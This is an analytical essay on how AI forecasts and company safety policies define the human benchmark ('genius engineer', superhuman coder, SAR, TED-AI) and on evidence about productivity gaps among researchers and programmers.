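# What "genius human engineer" should mean when AI systems are compared with human researchers

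## What does a forecast compare when it compares an AI with a genius engineer?

Forecasters usually measure artificial intelligence (AI) against people. One asks when an AI will program as well as a professional, another when it will do research as well as the best scientist at an AI company, and writers often use "genius" for the top of the scale. "Genius human engineer" is one of these comparisons, but no field has a standard definition of it, and two people can use it to mean very different humans. The difference matters because forecasters put the comparison into their calculations as a quantity of research labour, so their results depend on which human they mean.

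Forecasters distinguish *timelines* from *takeoff*. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the period after that, in which its abilities rise from about the human level to far above it. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, contrasts a gradual rise over years with an explosive one over days or weeks.

Both kinds of forecast need a reference level of ability, and it is nearly always a person's. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses "a human professional". His model's median estimate is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to performing practically all of them as well as a human professional. He guesses that going from there to AI far beyond people will take less than a year. If he had used a Nobel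 laureate instead, the first period would be longer and the second shorter, with no change in the technology.

### Research labour in, better algorithms out

The human also appears in forecasters' models. AI companies increasingly use AI to build the next AI, and forecasters want to know whether this will speed up progress. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, gives this as its reason for modelling the process.

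Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as using two inputs to produce better algorithms. The first is cognitive labour, the work people or AIs do when they think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code and interpret the results. The second is experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory has for testing such changes. If the two inputs are strong complements, a laboratory that doubles its researchers without buying more chips gains little, because the new researchers have to wait for computing power.

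Forecasters measure the gain from better algorithms in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the software. In Davidson's illustration, one computing operation used for training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A company can therefore raise its effective compute tenfold by improving its software, without buying more chips.

The simplest formula linking labour to progress is

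$$\text{pace of progress} \propto L^{\lambda}$$

The pace of progress is the percentage by which algorithms improve in a given period, such as a month. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and L is research labour, counted in researchers. The parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), sets how much it helps to add researchers who work side by side while experiment compute stays fixed. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace only 1.4 times, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. λ is likely to be below 1 wherever researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

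Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a fuller version:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is the research labour (called L above). β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A and holding A at its present level gives the simple rule again.

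Nobody has measured λ precisely. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40, at which a tenfold workforce would make progress 25 times as fast. At 0.5, it would be about three times as fast. A λ above 1 is hard to believe for a crowded laboratory, and Chan and colleagues are cautious about the data because the estimates use the number of published authors as a stand-in for labour and come from years in which compute grew along with the workforce. Some of the apparent effect of adding researchers may therefore be due to the added compute.

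Whatever the value of λ, L is a count, so forecasters have to choose its unit. Once AIs do most of the research, most of L is software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch, counts it in "digital worker" equivalents. Chan and colleagues count it in researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text, often a word or less) in a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced on average 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if one allows a factor of ten either way.

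The paper describes this workforce as equivalent to at least millions of "top human researchers". The division only converts tokens into working days, so it doesn't measure quality. The word "top" comes from a separate assumption, that AI will reach expert level while costing about as much to run as it does now. If the AI were assumed to have median ability instead, the division would still give 20 million.

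Chan and colleagues concede that headcount can mislead here, since even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Forecasters call much of the quality they have in mind *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tracks taste separately from coding, with milestones that run from replacing a company's coders to surpassing its best researcher. It separates the two because compute for experiments is limited, so faster coding leaves more experiments waiting for chips, while better taste gets more out of each experiment that runs.

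*Uplift* is how many times faster work goes with AI than it would with humans alone. The same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses estimates of uplift to work out how much effective compute fully automated coding will need. These estimates too depend on which humans are the baseline and what they could have done without help.

### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

The best-known phrase of this kind is "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The phrase sums up six properties of what he calls "powerful AI". The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use whatever a remote worker can use, from a keyboard to the internet, with more skill than "the most capable humans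 in the world". It works on its own for hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei repeated this definition with new numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He writes in one sentence that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that this imagined country can take ten cognitive actions for every one we take.

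Amodei offers that passage as a thought experiment for a national security adviser and says the analogy is imperfect, so it would be unfair to treat it as a specification. Readers still remember the numbers. The headline of the Fortune report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, promised every AI cluster "the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners", applying a number Amodei had imagined for one country to each cluster.

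Amodei's usage also varies. He described the country of geniuses in New Delhi in February 2026 as AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). Most humans can't do engineering, so an AI could meet that standard without matching a competent engineer at engineering. He used another scale to describe progress to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*, going from a smart high school student to a smart college student and then to PhD-level and professional work.

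### Seven choices left to the reader

Anyone who wants to turn the phrase into a value for L has to settle seven things first.

The comparison depends on the population, the rank within it and the tasks. The population could be all of humanity (as in New Delhi), working engineers or the staff of one AI company. The 2024 definition alone mentions a Nobel winner, the most capable humans in the world and a smart employee, which are presumably different ranks. The phrase "most relevant fields" leaves the tasks vague. The Nobel standard is also hard to apply to engineers, because there is no Nobel Prize in engineering, programming or mathematics, and no laureate performs at that level in most fields.

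The speed figure is less firm than it looks because it measures only how fast AI systems handle text. In a footnote, Amodei explains that they can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. But an engineer looking for the fault in a failed training run spends much of the time waiting for the next run, and Amodei acknowledges that the response time of software and of the physical world may slow the AI down. The definition gives the number of copies as "millions" in one sentence and a "million" in another, and the thought experiment then uses 50 million.

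Neither definition includes a price. An AI that matched a great engineer but cost a hundred times the engineer's salary would meet every condition, though few companies would use it. Davidson accounts for cost with the word "readily", which requires that adopting the AI would be profitable. METR has proposed a direct measure, the "expenditure horizon", which according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares the cost of achieving the same improvement with an AI and with a human.

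The last question is whether the human has AI tools. Amodei reports that by January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. An AI might outperform such an engineer working without AI, yet add little to what the same engineer already gets done with a slightly older model.

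Suppose a forecaster writes, "By 2027 an AI company will have a country of genius engineers in its datacenter." An investor and a defence official could both accept this sentence and take it to mean the following.

| Choice | The investor | The defence official |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Employed software engineers | Every scientist and engineer in history |
| Rank | Top tenth | Above the best |
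| Tasks | Writing and repairing code | All research, including what to study |
| Speed | 10 times human | 100 times human |
| Copies | 1 million | 50 million |
| Cost | Below an engineer's salary | Whatever a state can pay |
| The human's tools | Current AI assistants | None |

If we simplify by counting a copy running at ten times human speed as ten people, the investor expects the labour of 10 million strong engineers, while the official expects that of 5 billion people, each better than anyone who has lived. That is a factor of 500 before allowing for the difference in quality. In the simple formula, this gap makes the official's expected pace of progress 22 times the investor's if λ is 0.5, and 500 times if λ is 1. The two readers would still be planning for very different futures even though a real laboratory would presumably run short of chips for experiments well before it had work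 for 5 billion researchers.

Actual readers have disagreed about the phrase in much the same way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* took Amodei to mean a million AIs "a bit smarter than the smartest humans" and perhaps 100 times faster, and complained that this was too tame. *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the scenario AI 2027, applies the same phrase to a superintelligence that would be much better than Einstein at physics and Sun Tzu at strategy.

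### Intelligence, achievement and output

Two readers could agree on all seven points and still disagree about what makes a person a genius. The word can refer to measured intelligence, meaning a very high score on reasoning tests. It can refer to an achievement, such as a discovery. It can also refer to productivity in a job, as with an engineer who gets several times as much done as a colleague.

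Amodei draws on all three. His first condition concerns "pure intelligence", which a footnote explains as general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He calls the question of whether a single general factor lies behind these "a debate for another time". The Nobel Prize, however, rewards achievement, and the smart employee is a standard of job performance.

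He does argue that ability and achievement are linked. He observes that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used to edit genes. He concludes that more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The argument has some merit, although repeat success may also come from the better laboratories and funding that a first success brings.

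Amodei writes that extra intelligence might do little for today's particle physicists beyond getting a bigger accelerator built sooner, because they are already very ingenious but lack the data to choose between their theories. An engineer at an AI company who has more good ideas than chips to test them on is in a similar position.

Some forecasters use "genius" on its own to name a stage of AI progress. *A Memo on Takeoff*, a set of notes from a talk, places "Genius" between the research scientist and superintelligence and defines it as "qualitatively better than human researchers", so the term no longer refers to a human.

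The L in the production function stands for work done. To convert a test score or a medal into L, a forecaster must first estimate how much more research someone with that score or medal does than an ordinary colleague with the same chips.

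## How do forecasters and AI companies define the human in the comparison?

Forecasters who build models have to make the seven choices because the calculation needs a figure for L. Their definitions are much narrower than Amodei's, and most refer to the staff of a single AI company.

Davidson's "human professional" dates from 2023. Two companion papers to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, were published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder", and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) adds a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR). In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the Automated Coder (AC) and Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and redefined SAR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) restated the definition of SAR again in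 November 2026.

| Definition | Population | Rank | Tasks | Speed | Copies | Cost | The human's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's AGI (2023) | Professionals in every field | "A human professional" | Practically all cognitive tasks | Not set | Not set | Profitable to adopt | Not stated |
| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | One AI company's engineers | The best | Coding for AI research | 30 times the best engineer | 30 per engineer | 5% of the company's compute | Not stated |
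| SAR (April 2025) | AI researchers | The best | All AI research | 30 times | 30 per researcher | 5% of compute | Not stated |
| AC (December 2025) | One AI company's coders | The staff as it is | Coding | Enough to match the staff | As many as the budget allows | 5% of compute | No AI |
| SAR (December 2025) | One AI company's researchers | Everyone as good as the best | Research taste, plus coding at AC level | Enough to match that staff | As many as the budget allows | 1% of compute (5% for coding) | No AI |
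| TED-AI (December 2025) | US remote workers | Top experts by name, jobholders in the test | 95% of remote jobs | Not set | Enough for any 10% of the jobs | Half of US AI compute | Not stated |
| SAR (November 2026) | AI researchers worldwide | A team of the best | AI research | Left to the company's judgement | Left to the company's judgement | Left to the company's judgement | No AI |

### Davidson's professional

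Davidson's forecast ends at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could readily do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He doesn't say which professional, though the phrase suggests an ordinary competent one. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a person does with the brain, so a plumber's assessment of the pipes under a sink counts, as does an analyst's report.

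Besides the profit condition, "readily" means that organisations could adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made this a priority. Davidson also distinguishes performing a task, which requires only that the AI is good enough, from automating it, which also requires enough copies to replace everyone who does it. One working copy would therefore satisfy his definition of AGI, and so would a collection of narrow AIs working together.

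He admits that the percentage of tasks an AI can perform will be hard to measure, and that the economy keeps adding new tasks. For research, his standard is also too low to identify genius, because an AI could match the ordinary professional in every occupation and still choose worse experiments than the ten best people at an AI company.

Davidson's later paper with Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), uses the term ASARA for AI that can fully automate AI research, defined as AI that can replace every human researcher, including the best one. This standard is much higher than a professional's, though it covers a smaller range of tasks than his earlier work.

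### From the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder

A superhuman coder is an AI that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must cover every specialism on the staff. Lifland and Jurkovic measure speed by the time it takes to finish a task, which avoids the weakness of Amodei's figure for reading and writing text. They count implementing experiments as coding, but not choosing which experiments to run. They expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they don't require it.

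In the companion paper, Kokotajlo and Lifland require 30 agents for each human *researcher*, not each research engineer. A company with 100 research engineers among 400 research staff would need 12,000 agents if all the research staff were counted, but 3,000 if only the engineers were.

Either way, the workforce is very large. If an agent working 30 times as fast counts as 30 workers, then 30 agents amount to 900 of the company's best engineers for every person they are counted against. Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless expected the superhuman coder to make algorithms improve only five times as fast. They guessed that coding would become about 100 times as fast, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

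Doing the best engineer's job also means more than writing good code on request. Lifland and Jurkovic split the job into conditions that get harder step by step:

- At the start, the AI completes projects that would take a person about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests to check its work.
- It then handles codebases of more than 500,000 lines.
- Next it does so without the tests, from a vague description of what the project should deliver.
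- After that it works on several projects that depend on each other, and then on the actual projects of an AI company.
- Only then does it have to become 30 times faster and more numerous.

Most published coding tests resemble the first items on this list, and an AI that passes them may still be several steps away from doing the engineer's job.

The December 2025 model dropped both multiples. It also changed the human comparison from the best engineer to the company's whole coding staff, including its average members. An AC, given 5% of the company's compute, must be as productive at coding on its own as the company's current coders would be without any AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the same point as when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

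The group describes AC as "full automation of coding", which is misleading. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, assumes that coding uplift will be about 20 when AC arrives (the full model's median is 32), compared with his estimate of 2 for August 2026. An uplift of 20 means that engineers with AI would code 20 times as fast as engineers without it. But under the definition of AC, AI alone at that threshold is only as fast as engineers alone. Removing the engineers at that point would therefore reduce a company's coding speed by 95%.

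A company at AC would find losing its engineers no worse than losing its AI, but either loss would be terrible. Engineers who work with AI can spend all their time on the few things it does badly, and a small amount of human work there presumably helps a lot. In practice, the company would keep both the engineers and the AI.

### Three versions of the Superhuman AI Researcher

The definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has changed more than that of any other milestone, though its name has stayed the same. In April 2025 it meant an AI that could do the job of the best human AI researcher, including research taste, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents as the company had researchers. The agents also had to match other top researchers with complementary skills.

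The December 2025 version removed the multiples and separated taste from coding. It compares the AI with an imaginary staff that has as many researchers as the company has now, each as skilled as the company's top researcher and none using AI. A SAR must match that whole staff's research taste while using 1% of the company's compute. It must also qualify as an AC, for which it may use 5%. The AI Futures Project allows more compute for coding because people at AI companies now put more labour into code than into choosing experiments.

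For a company with 200 researchers, the old definition of an SAR implied the labour of 180,000 top researchers, while the new one implies the labour of 200. In the simple formula, this 900-fold difference in labour changes the pace of progress 30-fold if λ is 0.5. Reaching the multiples would also take time. For the superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimates for getting from human speed and cost to the 30-fold standard were six to seven months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the professional forecasters they consulted estimated 13.5 months.

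By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were describing SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. The human standard had changed from the top researcher at one company to a team drawn from the whole world. This may not raise the bar much, since the leading AI companies already employ many of the people who would be on such a team, but it means nobody can identify the standard from a company's staff list. Comparing a 2025 forecast for SAR with a 2026 one therefore requires checking which definition each uses.

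Commentators blur the term further. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi warns that people discussing timelines are talking about different milestones. He describes SAR as AI that can narrowly take over AI research, and uses "superintelligence" for both SAR and TED-AI. The AI Futures Project treats superintelligence as a separate, higher milestone, and does the same for the Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the top human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.

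"Genius" has no fixed place on these scales either. The AI 2027 story, as quoted in *When Decades Become Days*, describes a fictional AI that is twice as far beyond "the best human genius" as that genius is beyond a typical scientist at a leading lab. The genius here is a person, apparently the top researcher. In *A Memo on Takeoff*, which takes its stages from a talk by Kokotajlo, the genius is an AI. The first stage is the *research engineer*, a coding agent that actually works and speeds up AI research significantly. The second is the *research scientist*, an AI that writes papers on its own, at which point a chief executive can talk to the computing cluster. The genius comes third, followed by *superintelligence*, which can do anything and equals 100,000 human teams.

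The AI model Claude condensed the notes, so their exact wording is weak evidence. Still, an AI as good as the best human researcher would reach genius level in the story but fall just short of it on the ladder, where a genius has to be better than human researchers.

### Top experts and remote jobs

TED-AI extends the comparison beyond AI research. In short, it means an AI that equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Under the full test, an AI dropped into the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

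The name and the test describe different people. Most remote jobs belong to ordinary professionals, and an AI can take over a job without being as good as the world's leading expert in it. The best scientists and engineers hold some of these jobs, but they could easily fall within the 5% that the test leaves out, so an AI could pass without matching any of them. Read literally, the test sets a standard closer to Davidson's professional than to a country of geniuses. The AI Futures Project clearly intends something stronger, and it cautions that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

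The compute condition resembles Davidson's distinction between performing and automating. If half the country's AI compute is just enough for 10% of the jobs, all of it would be enough for 20%, and replacing 95% of remote workers would take nearly five times the compute the country has. The November 2026 update briefly describes TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. That description omits the compute condition, so a reader could easily think the jobs would disappear as soon as TED-AI arrived.

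### The human in AI companies' safety thresholds

AI companies use similar comparisons to decide when to add protections. Their safety policies require these once a system reaches a set level of ability in certain areas, one of which is AI research.

In March 2025, Anthropic set two thresholds for AI research under its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). An AI would reach the lower one by fully automating entry-level AI research work, and the higher one by dramatically speeding up AI progress. An entry-level researcher is a much lower standard than a genius, but even this standard proved hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but conceded that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

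Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the new threshold doesn't mention a human. An AI reaches it by compressing two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve. The two readings differ greatly because, with λ below 1, doubling every researcher's productivity less than doubles the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues similarly say of their own estimate that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

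The threshold still involves people indirectly, because human researchers set the pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic used to compare AI with one of its junior employees and now compares it with a whole field over seven years.

Another difference, shown by events in 2026, is that Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of a company's whole research effort. In August Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in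 *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the safety report for Anthropic's newest model, dated the day before, says that this model has not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because a single model does not have a pace of progress.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind used other human comparisons in the policies they published in 2025. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an AI reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, that would amount to hiring 1,000 such engineers, and the company would still depend on its own people for ideas. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described an AI that could replace researchers rather than assist them. It could fully automate the work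 of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

OpenAI's wording may change, because the company was revising the framework as of August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has also described its progress in days of work, with its agents doing three for every one its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. This measures only the quantity of work, so it would be the same whether the agents spent those days on new training methods or on tidying up old code.

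### Doing the job or winning the choice

Most of these definitions use one of two tests. An AI passes a person test when it does the job of a particular human, such as the best researcher. It passes a substitution test when a company would rather keep the AI than the humans. The superhuman coder and Anthropic's entry-level researcher are defined by person tests, while AC and the latest SAR are defined by substitution tests.

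Tests that compare an AI with a person are easier to picture, but they depend on someone's list of the job's tasks. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* reads the AI 2027 milestones strictly, so that a superhuman coder has to beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest. (Amdahl's law says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow.) An AI that was far better than the best engineer at nearly everything, but poor at finding faults in long training runs, would fail this test even if a company was already getting more from it than from its entire human staff.

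The test can also overrate the AI. If the testers include only tasks they can score automatically, the AI may pass without the judgement the company pays its best engineer for. A person test that doesn't limit the AI's price has the same gap as Amodei's definition, because a brilliant AI researcher would pass even if it were too expensive to copy.

A substitution test combines quality, speed, numbers and price, because a company choosing between AI and people has to weigh them together. But nobody can tell from the result how much each one mattered. A company might prefer its AI to the world's best researchers because each copy is a better scientist than any of them, or because 100,000 mediocre copies get through more experiments than 50 brilliant people. Both cases would count as SAR, although only the first involves anything like a genius.

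If the compute budget isn't fixed, the result also depends on the company, because a firm with a huge supply of chips could pass with the same AI that a smaller firm fails with. The December 2025 definitions avoid this by setting the budget at 1% or 5% of compute, but the one-sentence versions omit it.

No company will carry out the experiment, either, so managers would have to guess how their staff would perform without AI. That gets harder as the staff forget how to work alone. Engineers who have handed almost all their coding to AI for two years, and who now maintain code that no human wrote, would do badly if the AI vanished. The company could then pass the substitution test partly because its people had got worse. The December wording for AC partly avoids this problem because it places the AI in the company as it stood at the time of writing, when coders still remembered how to work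 without AI.

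## How much more do the best researchers and engineers produce than ordinary ones?

Several milestones compare an AI with the best researcher at a company, and the definition of the Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) uses the gap between the best researcher and the median one. To quantify any of these milestones, a forecaster needs to know the size of that gap. Published estimates range from about 2 times to more than 50 times. Much of this variation comes from people measuring different things, such as papers, hours of debugging, colleagues' opinions or pay. The estimates also depend heavily on whether the best person is compared with the median or the worst.

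### Counting papers

The oldest evidence is the statistician Alfred Lotka's *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), which counted the papers of 6,891 chemists in an index covering 1907 to 1916 and the contributions of 1,325 physicists in a history of physics. Close to 60% of each group had a single entry, and the number of people with n entries was about 1/n² of the number with one. So for every 100 chemists with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten.

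This pattern, now called Lotka's law, is a poor guide to ability. Many of the chemists with one paper had presumably written it as students and then left research, while those with ten had worked in a laboratory for the whole decade. The index also leaves out everyone who tried to publish and failed.

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley avoided some of these problems by comparing people at the same laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. He found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others. He pointed out that people differ far less in simpler activities, such as running a mile or speaking quickly.

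Zener (1968) re-examined the Los Alamos data, in which 161 men published 258 papers in four years. More than a third of them published nothing, and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the total. Luck can't account for all of this, because if every man had been equally productive, with papers arriving at random at an average of 1.6 each, only about 20% would have had none. But Los Alamos was a nuclear weapons laboratory, and some of the men without papers may have been doing excellent work they weren't allowed to publish.

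### How small advantages multiply

Shockley also offered an explanation for the size of the gaps. To publish a paper, he argued, a scientist has to do eight things:

- think of a good problem
- work on it
- recognise a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write it up
- write well enough
- learn from criticism
- submit the paper to a journal
- make the changes the journal asks for

A scientist who fails at any one of them publishes nothing, so Shockley multiplied the abilities together where one might have expected him to add them up:

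$$P = F_1 \times F_2 \times \dots \times F_8$$

P is the rate of publishing, and each F is one ability, which we can score from 0 to 1 as the chance of getting past the step that requires it. Someone with a 50% chance at every step finishes one paper in 256 attempts, while someone with a 75% chance finishes one in ten. The better scientist is only one and a half times as good at each step but publishes about 26 times as much. Someone 10% better at every step would publish about twice as much.

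The same reasoning explains the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. If Shockley's model is right, the logarithm of output should therefore follow a bell curve, which is what he found in the publication rates. Output itself then has a lognormal distribution, with most people close together at the low end and a few far above them. Each standard deviation (SD) up the scale multiplies output by a fixed factor, whereas in a normal distribution it adds a fixed amount.

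Under this model, a person can be far more productive than colleagues without being extraordinary at anything, so a test of any single ability, including intelligence, could easily miss them. The model also implies that the gap depends on how people organise the work. If a laboratory employs an editor who turns everyone's notes into publishable papers, writing ability stops mattering and the gap shrinks from 26 times to about 17. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company who has good ideas can leave the code to an engineer or, increasingly, to an AI.

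Shockley's list is only a plausible story, since nobody scored the Los Alamos staff on the eight abilities. The engineering blog post *Product Design vs Research* (2016) compares his formula to the Drake equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy, because both are useful mainly for getting people to discuss the factors. Zener (1970) fitted Shockley's data very well with only three factors, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. Shockley took the pattern as evidence of some fundamental mental trait, but a count of publications can't show whether a trait, a good supervisor or a well-equipped laboratory produced them. He later promoted eugenics, and the essay *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* traces the roots of those views to the 1957 paper.

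Zener also conceded that Shockley's samples were too small to tell his three-factor curve from a lognormal or a Pareto distribution, the family to which Lotka's law belongs. The difference matters for studying geniuses because the curves look alike for most of the staff but differ at the very top. If we search 10,000 researchers instead of 1,000, the best one we find will typically have about ten times as much output under Lotka's law, but only about one and a half times as much under a lognormal distribution in which each SD doubles output. The statistical essay *Leaky Pipelines* warns that people who fit power laws like Lotka's often haven't compared them carefully with a lognormal, which sometimes fits better. We therefore can't tell from ordinary laboratories' data how far the best scientist in the world is ahead of the best one in a single laboratory.

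### The 10x programmer

Engineers have their own version of this claim, the "10x programmer" who does the work of ten. Its best-known source is an experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, which tested whether programmers worked faster at a live terminal than by handing in their programs and waiting for the results. The researchers gave 12 experienced programmers two problems, one in algebra and one about finding a way through a maze. The differences between the people were much larger than the differences between the two ways of working. On the algebra problem, the slowest programmer needed 170 hours to find and fix the errors and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

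In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999), the computer scientist Lutz Prechelt showed why nobody should use this number. The ratio pools people who worked at a terminal with people who didn't, and people who wrote in a high-level language with people who wrote in a low-level one that takes more work, so part of the gap comes from the tools. It also compares the best person with the worst. One programmer's terrible week can double such a ratio, and the ratio grows with the size of the group even when people differ no more than before.

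Prechelt proposed comparing the typical member of the fastest quarter with the typical member of the slowest quarter. In a large collection of programming experiments, he found that the slower of the two usually took two to three times as long, and rarely more than four times as long.

A made-up population shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose programming speed is lognormal and each SD makes a person 1.5 times as fast. The same population then gives all of these ratios:

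| Comparison | Group of 12 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 3.8 | 14 |
| Best with median | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Fastest quarter with slowest quarter | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The top right cell supports the claim that 10x programmers exist, and the middle row shows that the best programmer in a dozen is about twice as fast as an ordinary one. Both are true of these people, but the 10x figure compares the best programmer with the worst. Forecasters need the comparison with the median, because AI companies don't measure their progress against their worst engineer.

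Prechelt's data come from controlled experiments, in which everyone solves the same problem and is timed until their program works. At a company, a great engineer may save a year of work by recognizing that a program isn't needed. Timed exercises don't measure that judgement, so they probably understate how much engineers differ in value to an employer.

### What AI researchers think of their colleagues

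To estimate this gap in AI research, forecasters have mostly asked people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the replies.

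A real company is neither all-best nor all-median, so the two forecasters needed a smaller number for the gain from raising its existing staff to the level of its best member. They assumed this would capture half of the speed-up on a multiplicative scale, so they took the square root of 6.25. They gave the resulting estimate of 2.5 a 90% range of 1.25 to 5. The 2.5 figure therefore comes from the same eight answers as the 6.25, plus this assumption.

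The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25. If the effects of taste and other skills multiply, engineering and the other skills account for the remaining factor of about 1.9. Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. The company's best researcher would then have about 10 to 30 times the taste of the median researcher worldwide, but only about 3 times that of the median researcher at the company. A forecaster who compares the best researcher with the median one could mean either ratio unless they name the population.

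For its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project defined the quantity more narrowly, as the top researcher's value per selected experiment divided by the median researcher's. This excludes any advantage from running more experiments. The group surveyed 12 people and settled on a ratio of about 3.7, which it uses in its forecasts to set how much AI gains from better taste. In the model, the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by roughly 1.5.

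That is the same spread as among the made-up programmers above, and it's close to what Prechelt found for real programmers. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither result confirms the other, because Prechelt timed people writing programs and the AI Futures Project asked for opinions about choosing experiments.

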